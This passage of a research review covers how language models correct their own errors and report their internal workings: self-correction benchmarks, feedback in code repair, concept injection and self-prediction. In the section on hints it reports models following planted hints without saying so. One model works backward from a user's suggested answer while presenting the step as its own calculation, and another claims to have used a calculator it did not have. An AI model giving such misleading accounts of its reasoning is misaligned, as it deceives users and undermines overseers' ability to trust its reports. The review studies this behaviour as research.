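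Eight models attempted six sets of problems, first with a perfect verifier, which used the answer key to decide whether another round was needed. Accuracy was 20–40% higher than with an ordinary chain of thought, though some of the gain may have come from better first attempts. The verifier told the model only that its answer was wrong, so the model had to find the mistake itself.

When their reasoning was divided into separate thoughts, models restarted before the first mistake 60–80% of the time, so the reasoning they kept was sound. With an ordinary chain of thought, they did so 30–45% of the time. Restarts from sound reasoning were two to four times as likely to produce the right answer. Samanta and colleagues used three other language models to locate the first mistake. All three agreed only 51% of the time, so the comparison between the two formats is more reliable than the exact percentages.

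Numbering the steps made errors easier for the models to locate because the written work was clearer, but it gave the models no new access to their internal processing.

The gains disappeared when the models had to check their own answers. They flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also about a third of right ones. Overall, they corrected 6.2% of initially wrong answers and made 10.9% of initially right ones wrong. Running the check nine times and revising only when all nine agreed didn't solve the problem, because the models made fewer right answers wrong (6.0%) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (3.5%).

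The procedure did much better after Samanta and colleagues added a rule that restored the model's first answer when an attempt ended in either of two ways. When an attempt ended with the model judging its answer wrong but failing to find a bad step, 51.3% of the answers that had been right at first were wrong at the end. When the model ran out of rounds without ever approving an answer, the figure was 77.4%. Restoring the first answer in both situations produced a small net gain. Because the researchers chose the rule after seeing these results, it might work less well on other problems.

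The rule is a crude substitute for better self-knowledge. The models' verdicts on their own answers were too unreliable to follow every time, but a conflict between two of their judgments indicated when to ignore them. Detecting errors was clearly the weakest step, because the same models could often locate and repair an error once they were told, based on the answer key, that there was one. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the repairs are genuine self-correction or just well-organised resampling.

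### The same error from a different speaker

When a model leaves an error in place, it may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. The model replies that this is wrong and that the answer is 2. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. The model can continue from there, but in Tsui's example it ends its reply without correcting the error.

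The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui measures how often a model reaches the right final answer in each version, and defines the gap as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

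A gap of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The gap also counts as 0 if the model never gets the right answer when the error is in the user's message. On the school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its gap was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 0.97.

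On average, 14 non-reasoning models lost 64.5% of their ability to recover from an error when it appeared as their own, a gap Tsui calls the Self-Correction Blind Spot. The gap was smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. The models' average accuracies show how large the change was:

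| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

#### Why one word makes such a difference

Tsui traces the gap to training. People who write example answers for models usually write polished answers without false starts. In five common training collections, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no gap, and several of them most often began with "Wait" when continuing after an error in their own reply.

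To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and corrections. After training, the gap between its ability to correct the user's errors and its own was 76.0% smaller. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model got much better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. Part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user on two of the three sets of problems, but most came from better self-correction. On school mathematics, its recovery rate from errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

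Tsui also steered two small models along a direction that represented whose turn the error was in, computed as the average difference between their activations in the two versions. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user's side raised its recovery on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

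None of these changes gave the model any information about how the error had arisen. Tsui had inserted the error, so the model's own processing hadn't produced it, and the models can't have failed for lack of an accurate account of how they reached their answers. They already had the knowledge to fix the error, and changing the speaker or adding one word was enough to make them use it. Similarly, people rejected their own arguments after mistaking them for someone else's.

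The results are less informative about weaker kinds of access. Tsui didn't ask the models whether they thought their replies were right, so a model that stopped after "The answer is 3" might have rated that answer as doubtful if asked. An internal error signal might also have been present without affecting what the model wrote. Something inside the model had to respond to the error for the model to correct it after "Wait".

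#### How far the result reaches

The two versions differ in whose turn it is as well as in who appears to have written the error. A model is expected to reply when the error is in a user's message, but an error at the end of its own answer comes at a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences, and limits the claim to the speaker's role in the conversation. Some of the gap may come from a tendency to stop at the end of an answer rather than a reluctance to find fault with oneself.

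"Wait" isn't completely neutral, either. In ordinary writing it often comes just before someone notices a mistake, so it hints that there is one. Every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the hint was always correct. The tests therefore don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. According to the revision formula, that rate matters most for models that are usually right.

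The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, although a few of these successes could be lucky second attempts. For the other 90% or so, the test can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

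The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often deployed models miss errors they could have fixed. The model would often never have made the inserted error itself, so it may well know the right answer. When a model makes its own mistake, the gap in knowledge that caused it may also prevent the model from noticing it, whether the mistake is presented as the model's or someone else's.

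## Behavioural tests with outside feedback

A model that lacks the knowledge to notice its own mistake has to get that knowledge from outside. It can come from a failed test, a compiler or a person, and the amount of detail varies. If a model can repair its errors after learning only that it was wrong, correction requires very little understanding of what went wrong. Who can write a diagnosis, and what the diagnosis is about, matter if the model needs a full one.

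### From a verdict to a diagnosis

Take again the program that counts the days between two dates and gives February 28 days in every year. The model that wrote it could receive any of these messages:

| Feedback | Message to the model | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The program is wrong. | Where the mistake is, what it is and how to fix it |
| Location | The mistake is in the list of month lengths. | Which length is wrong, and when |
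| Counterexample | From 28 February to 1 March 2024, the program returns 1 instead of 2. | Whether the program missed a leap day, left out the final day or did something else |
| Diagnosis | February has 29 days in leap years, and 2024 was one. | How to write the leap-year rule |

The order is only rough. For this program, the location probably helps more than the counterexample. Also, a comment in words isn't always a diagnosis. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark for conversations about code, simulates feedback from novices, who often just restate the error the model has already seen.

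Even the full diagnosis describes the program, not the processing that produced it. A programmer who has never seen the model's activations could write the same diagnosis after reading the code. So if diagnoses help, that doesn't show that models need an accurate account of how they produced their answers.

### Knowing where the mistake is

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order. For four kinds, people marked the first mistake in each solution, with almost perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly said there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

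The researchers then used the marked locations to repair the solutions. Their software cut each solution off just before the first mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite the next step, up to eight times, until it produced a different one. PaLM 2 then finished the solution. For comparison, the software also restarted solutions from a random step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, restarting at the mistake | Wrong answers fixed, restarting at a random step |
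|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabetical order | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Using the true location roughly doubled the number of repairs, and more than tripled it for the bracket puzzles, which had the longest solutions. Most of the wrong answers still remained wrong. The software deleted the bad step and prompted PaLM 2 for another, without indicating that there had been a mistake or what it was. These corrections therefore didn't require the model to give an accurate account or have a reportable sense of error, because the markings already showed that there was a mistake and where it was.

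A trained model can also supply the mistake's location. Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller model on four of the five puzzles and tested it on the one left out. In four of the five tests, it found mistakes more accurately than the larger PaLM 2 did when prompted. Its accuracy was still well below the 60–70% at which they estimated that restarting would fix more answers than it broke on most of the puzzles. Later models also had trouble finding mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models fail to locate errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution for comparison.

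### What an explanation adds

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, had nine models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct one and wrote several kinds of reflection on its mistake. A script blanked out the correct answer wherever it appeared in the reflections, and the model tried the question again. GPT-4 had 214 errors to fix:

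| What GPT-4 had when it tried again | Errors fixed |
|---|---:|
| Only the news that it had been wrong | 41 (19%) |
| Its own general advice | 54 (25%) |
| Its own instructions for solving the problem | 63 (29%) |
| Its own explanation of the error | 90 (42%) |
| Its own worked solution | 139 (65%) |
| All its reflections, with the answers left in | 185 (86%) |

An explanation more than doubled the number of repairs compared with a bare verdict, but this is weaker evidence for self-understanding than it looks. GPT-4 could see the correct answer when it wrote the explanations, and Renze and Guven acknowledge that they pointed indirectly towards that answer even after it was blanked out. The study also didn't check whether the explanations were true. The benefit varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.2% with explanations and 81.3% with the bare verdict.

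The bare verdict isn't an empty message either, since ruling out one of four options lets random guessing fix a third of the errors.

A worked solution helped GPT-4 much more than an explanation of its error, and a newer study found a similar pattern without revealing the answer. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had models answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. A separate verifier model checked each step against the passages. When it found a fault, it could send a diagnosis, guidance on what to do next, or both.

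| Model answering | No checking | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

A diagnosis of what was wrong with a step helped all three models, but guidance on how to fix it helped more. Adding the diagnosis to the guidance made little difference.

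The verifier in the bottom row was a version of Qwen3 8B that the researchers had trained to find faulty steps. When the ordinary Qwen3 8B checked its own steps, its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 77.5%. The trained copy read the same passages and steps, had no access to the first model's activations, and raised accuracy to 86.3%. The ordinary model lacked skill at checking, which it could get from training. However, the training examples came from a larger model, so the verifier had already learned from an outside source.

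*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that good diagnoses matter for correcting code. GPT-4 wrote programs, was given the test failures, and explained them before attempting repairs. Only 33.3% of the repaired programs passed when GPT-4 used its own explanations, compared with 52.6% when it used explanations written by human programmers. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker models. The human programmers had no access to GPT-4's internal workings, so their advantage must have come from understanding the code better.

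Once a model has a good diagnosis, a counterexample may not add much. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested a code reviewer that gives a verdict and a diagnosis, with or without a small program that generates failing inputs. Scores were higher without the program in nine of twelve settings. However, the reviewer had produced the program in only 27% of its reviews with one model and 51% with another, so the two conditions were often identical. In a worked example from *FeedbackEval* (2025), by contrast, vague feedback led to a superficial change that left the bug in place.

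### Repairing or starting again

As with unaided revision, some of the gain from feedback may come from the extra attempt. To find out what the feedback itself contributes, researchers have to compare repair with the same number of fresh attempts, in which the model sees only the original task.

Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with writing new ones, using GPT-4 on competition-style programming problems. Writing ten programs and repairing each once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of writing 20 new programs. Writing two programs and attempting ten repairs on each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of writing 22 new ones. Repair seems to work best when at least one of the initial programs is nearly right, which is more likely when there are several different ones.

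Newer models use feedback better. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models error messages and up to four chances to repair each program. Every model improved on its single-attempt score, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one set of problems and by 16.0 to 30.0 on another. Repair did at least as well as fresh attempts for three of the four models on which the two were compared, but worse for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on the first set, but some of it may have come from fixing its format, because its written reasoning sometimes prevented the software from extracting its first program.

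The models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the program uses something it never defined, and about 45% of assertion errors, where it runs but gives a wrong result. The message for a name error identifies the undefined name, which is nearly a diagnosis. With an assertion error, the model has to work out the cause itself. Name errors are probably easier to fix anyway, so the difference in messages can't explain the whole gap.

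In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared four kinds of retry on 378 short programming tasks. In the first, the model started afresh. In the second, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. The third added the test output, and the fourth also asked the model to write a diagnosis before repairing the program. Each model had up to eight retries.

| Qwen2.5-Coder size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and diagnosis |
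|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Test output appears to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but the score is 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. Test output was not measurably better than the bare notice at any model size. Verma's explanation is that a model that sees its failed program sticks too closely to it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Writing a diagnosis made the model stick somewhat less closely to the old program, but it took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh.

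These are small models, and the penalty shrinks as first attempts get better. A version of DeepSeek-Coder that initially solved 20% of the tasks lost 13.8 points when it saw its failed program with the notice, while the largest Qwen model lost 1.9. Today's leading models may therefore not do worse with test output, and Arimbur's results suggest that more capable models gain from it.

In the fresh attempts, the model isn't told that it failed, sees none of its earlier work and receives no diagnosis. The tests reject the wrong program, and the model eventually writes one that passes. If the system includes the model and the tests, it has replaced its wrong output with a better one, even though no part of it had information about the model's internal states. If the system is the model alone, it is harder to say that it corrected anything, since it only answered the same question again.

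### Empty, shuffled and false feedback

Replacing a diagnosis with a false one, while keeping everything else the same, directly tests whether the diagnosis matters. If the model repairs its program equally well, the repair didn't depend on the content of the diagnosis. Several recent experiments come close to this test.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied 290 cases in which a small model had already failed a programming task eight times. The model got four more attempts under each of several conditions, and a solution had to pass tests that never appeared in the prompt.

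| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---:|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and the tests it had failed | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

In İşcan's study, real test results led to more than twice as many solutions as generic bullet points of the same number and layout, so the content of the feedback mattered. Verma found no such difference. The findings may differ because İşcan used only hard cases and showed up to six failed tests at a time. But İşcan's real test results only made up for the harm of showing the model its failed program. Their advantage over generic bullet points also reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be robust.

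Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, found a much larger effect of diagnosis. They let a model revise its own program for ten rounds until it had settled on a wrong version, then tried different kinds of feedback. One bug was in how the program handled trailing spaces in file patterns. Generic feedback and feedback that didn't match the bug both left the program passing 40% of the hidden tests. An error message raised the average to 52%, but individual runs ranged from worse than before to fully correct. When given a diagnosis of the root cause, the model fully repaired the program in all five runs.

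This is what we would expect if correct diagnoses can help a stuck model succeed. However, the researchers say they chose this bug and one other partly because the feedback had produced an interesting contrast. The result therefore shows that diagnosis can be decisive, but not how often it is.

*REFLEX* (2026) varied the evidence used to diagnose errors. One model proposed ways to control a simulated two-part arm, and a critic commented after seeing an image of how the arm had behaved. With the right image, the system reached its target after 5.5 model calls on average. It needed 9.5 with a blank image and 14.7 with an image from a different attempt. The difference between the results for the blank and wrong images is within the margin of error, but both were clearly worse than the right image on the study's overall measure of progress. All ten runs reached the target in every condition.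 Misleading evidence slowed correction but did not prevent it, because the next trial still showed whether the arm was doing better.

All three experiments changed what the model learned about a program or an arm. The closest match to human confabulation would be to give a model a false account of its own processing without changing the facts about its output, and none of the experiments did this.

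### Learning from written lessons

The best argument for diagnosis is that it can make better use of each failure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's attempt earns a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score of zero on the dates program carries very little information. A written note that February's length depends on the year could help the model fix the program on its next attempt and write other programs that handle dates.

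*Reflexion* (2023) was an early method of this kind, in which a model writes a reflection after each failure and reads it before trying again. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, the model solved 60% without revision. It did no better when it saw its test failures but wrote no reflection. When it wrote reflections but had no tests, it solved 52%, a drop of four problems.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds written reflections to reinforcement learning and lets the model keep them for later tasks. In most of the settings tested, removing the reflections hurt performance more than removing only the memory of past ones. According to the paper, an inaccurate early reflection can also stay in memory and make recovery harder. A confabulated lesson can therefore keep hurting performance on later tasks, whereas a false explanation of a single program is often discarded with that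 program.

A useful reflection can still narrow a model's search too much. *VRL-Bench* (2026) reused two of the original Reflexion tasks and varied how often the model saw its stored reflections. On 100 questions that required combining facts, the model that always saw them led the model that never did by one or two points on the second to fourth attempts, but finished at 49% against 50%. On a set of simulated household tasks, the best of five schedules for showing reflections recovered 33 of 58 early failures, while the five together recovered 49. The model solved different problems when it saw different accounts of what went wrong, or none, so it is risky to use every remaining attempt on one diagnosis.

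### Where outside feedback runs out

A test checks only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose the model in the dates example had acted on its false diagnosis and added one day to every result. The program would then return 2 for 28 February to 1 March 2024, as the test requires. But it would also return 2 for 1 March to 2 March, where the right answer is 1, and it would be wrong for almost every other pair of dates. Either the correct diagnosis or a second test would have prevented this. Understanding the error accurately matters more when fewer tests exist to catch a bad repair.

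Feedback also tends to fix only the kind of error it reports. *MemShift* (2026) studied how models repair stored information about a person. When a model's program failed to run, the software sent it back to the model for correction. More of the programs then ran, but they repaired no more of the stored items. The correction messages contained none of the stored text, so they could help the model write working code without helping it get the information right.

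Mathematical proof avoids the problem of untested cases. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before. When a step fails, the checker shows the model where, and usually what remains to be proved. The model can revise until the checker accepts the proof, which is then valid even if the model's diagnosis of every earlier failure was wrong. But the checker can only verify a proof of the statement it has been given. If someone formalised "this program counts days correctly" in a way that left out leap years, a model could produce a valid proof for a program that gets leap years wrong.

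Much everyday work has no test or formal statement, and only the user knows what was wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without users' comments, and those made with comments were consistently better. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 54.7% with comments and 48.5% without. Since the models revised their answers in both conditions, the difference reflects information in the comments rather than an extra attempt. Better introspection would not have supplied this information, because the model did not contain it.

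Models also fail to make full use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model attempted a problem, and a second model with access to a nearly complete correct answer told it what to fix. After repeated attempts, the first model's accuracy still levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. Most of the remaining errors came from failing to act on the feedback rather than from faults in it. The researchers tested for overconfidence and ruled it out as the cause, so a more accurate sense of its own confidence would probably not have been enough to make the model follow the advice.

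## Tests of whether models report their own workings accurately

To check a model's account of its own processing, researchers first have to find out what the processing was. Addition is one of the few tasks they understand in fair detail. They compared what they had found with a model's account of how it added numbers, and the model's account was false.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

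Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to answer in one word. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others, and found two calculations running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
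- The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to something like an entry in an addition table, which gave a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither calculation carried a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

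Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without such guidance. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same of people's explanations.

The researchers also checked that the model used the table entry. The same entry was active when the model completed the date of a journal article. When they replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

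Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so it may have missed some carrying. Other models may also add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which doesn't involve carrying either. It works roughly like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

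Claude's false account of how it adds would probably do little harm if it had to correct a wrong sum. Suppose its size estimate had been too low and it had answered 85 instead of 95. If it then said it had forgotten to carry the 1, it would be wrong about the cause, but adding the numbers again longhand would still give the right answer, because that method works even though Claude hadn't used it the first time.

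When a model writes a sum out longhand, the carrying steps it writes down may become part of how it gets the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied this in three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The first had learned to imitate example answers. The second had also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third had added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

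Probes could read the carries from the activations about equally well in the first and third versions. However, changing this internal information rarely changed the answer the way changing a carry should. The most successful method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 tests on the third version and 1.6% on the first. The models contained information about carries, but Dalton couldn't show that they used it.

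The written carries had a clearer influence. Dalton hid parts of the third version's reasoning from it while it wrote the rest. Hiding a line that used a carry made little more difference than hiding a random line, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the line before. Hiding both lines changed the relevant digit more often than hiding two random lines, but it also changed other digits. The results don't establish that the third version relied on its written carries more than the first did.

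If an answer depends on a written carry, fixing a wrong carry should fix the answer, and anyone who can read the text can make that correction. Dalton points out that written reasoning can also preserve a mistake, because the model builds its later steps on that mistake.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers often plant a hint in the prompt. They might ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that an expert chose C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the test needs many questions.

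*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment with a subtler hint. Every example question in the prompt had its right answer listed first, which biased the models towards the first option. Models mostly don't mention the planted hints they use, and Dalton notes that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found unfaithful chains of thought in reasoning models too.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar omission by examining a model's activations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its activations showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine, but its written reasoning presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer. Without the hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. On a much easier problem, finding the square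 root of 0.64, its activations matched its written steps.

Checking the rest of the arithmetic wouldn't expose the mistake in the cosine problem, because 5 × 0.8 is 4. Someone would have to recalculate the cosine.

If a model's chain of thought never mentions an expert's remark that influenced its answer, nothing in the text shows that the answer depended on it. This omission matters most if the user later writes that the expert had been answering a different question. The model could still correct its error, without knowing what had caused it, by answering the question again with the remark removed.

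Hint experiments may also make chains of thought look less informative than they usually are, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate results, those results are more likely to reflect what the model did. Dalton cites research from 2026 that fits this argument. That research found that many of the tokens in a chain of thought were unnecessary for the final answer, but this was less true of harder problems.

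That is a good reason to trust written reasoning more on hard problems, but not completely. The cosine was too hard for Claude to calculate, and the hint let it skip the calculation. A chain of thought can also include every step the model needed and still omit why it preferred one answer to another.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In the addition and hint experiments, researchers had to infer what the model was doing, but in concept injection they know part of its internal state because they put it there. To get a vector for the concept "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026)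 points out that an experimenter can't set a particular representation inside a person's head and then ask about it.

When Lindsey injected an "all caps" vector into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing. Other models succeeded less often. Lindsey warns that models may invent the more colourful details, such as the claim that a thought stood out unnaturally.

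Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error detection. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn Claude said it was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test with a vector for "bread" added to Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same, so Claude must have used something in its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

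This check compares the output with what the model was about to write, not with the truth. It can catch a slip, like a typist hitting the wrong key, but it wouldn't catch an ordinary mistake. If the model was already heading for the wrong answer, that answer would pass the check.

#### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models detect injected concepts. Features in the later layers, which the researchers call gate features, make the models answer no by default when asked whether they detect one. When a concept is injected, features in earlier layers respond and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. Different concepts activate different early features, but those features act on the same gates.

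The ability to detect injections appeared when models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Before such training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one.

Training also seems to make models deny things they could report. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing anything may still have the information.

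*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found that one component controls whether a model reports a disturbance and another controls the location it reports. Giving the model the correct location didn't restore its report when the first component was off. This is some evidence that models have separate machinery for detecting a problem and for locating it.

#### Sensing that something is odd

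Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify what it was. They tested two large open models by injecting 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, of which there were 80 across the two models.

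The wrong guesses support their argument. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it named the wrong concept, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model that could partly sense the concept should have guessed something related to it.

Lederman and Mahowald think the models usually get the concept right only because the injection makes them more likely to write the word. In another experiment, they put the concept word into the conversation before asking the question. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

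Injections also made Qwen answer yes to some absurd questions. At one setting, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so the tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection.

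*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence that models have some access to the concept itself. When models had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, their choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one, compared with about 3.2 bits if every choice were correct. The study does not show whether models detect an injection and choose the concept in the same way.

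Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. They added a third condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody edited its activations directly. Four open models often reported this as an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. *Latent Introspection* replies that an unusual prompt changes the activations too, so the models may have detected a real change and been wrong only about its source.

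This dispute is important for deciding whether to call the ability introspection, but less so for error correction. A model that detects something odd can check its work whether an injection or a prompt caused it.

The bigger problem is that an ordinary error may not look odd. A model that has learned a false fact may recall it as smoothly as a true one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models can report more than artificial disturbances, since components that detect anomalies also help models report ordinary internal signals. But the overlap was moderate, and an ordinary signal need not indicate an error.

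#### An easy thing to report

A disturbance may also be much easier to report than the steps of a calculation. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had models read nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations. They tested OLMo 3 32B at several stages of its training:

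| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would score 11.1%. Early in training, the model contained the information but couldn't report it. By the end, it usually could report it.

The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained model with random parameters. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the model has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues point out that reporting such a trace requires much less than a general ability to inspect one's own processing.

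The result also depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed. When they disturbed a later layer at the same strength, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, so a poor result at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks introspective access.

### Predicting one's own answers

If models have privileged access to themselves, they should predict their own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of the answers it would give, such as the second letter of the next country it would add to a list. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal.

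Song and colleagues tested whether models could accurately report their own knowledge of language. They compared each model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. The judgments matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

These results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, and the two groups asked about different things. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

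Even Binder's result may not require a model to examine itself. Singh and colleagues note, and Binder and colleagues accept, that a model could predict its answer by simulating the process that would produce it. To predict the second letter of the next country on its list, it could work out which country it would name and take its second letter. An outsider can't simulate this process as accurately, so the model has privileged access, but it doesn't have to represent anything about its own processing.

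A model's prediction of its own answer doesn't reveal whether that answer is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If asked for the first letter of the answer it would give, it can correctly predict an S, because the prediction reproduces the error.

Knowing how one makes decisions could be more useful. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to classify things using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models reported those weights accurately, much as people in Morris and Carlson's studies could often say how they had weighed a choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training rather than observed themselves making the decisions. But a model that knew it gave too much weight to price when comparing homes could still adjust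 for that in later comparisons, without observing the bias at work.

### Accurate reports without better correction

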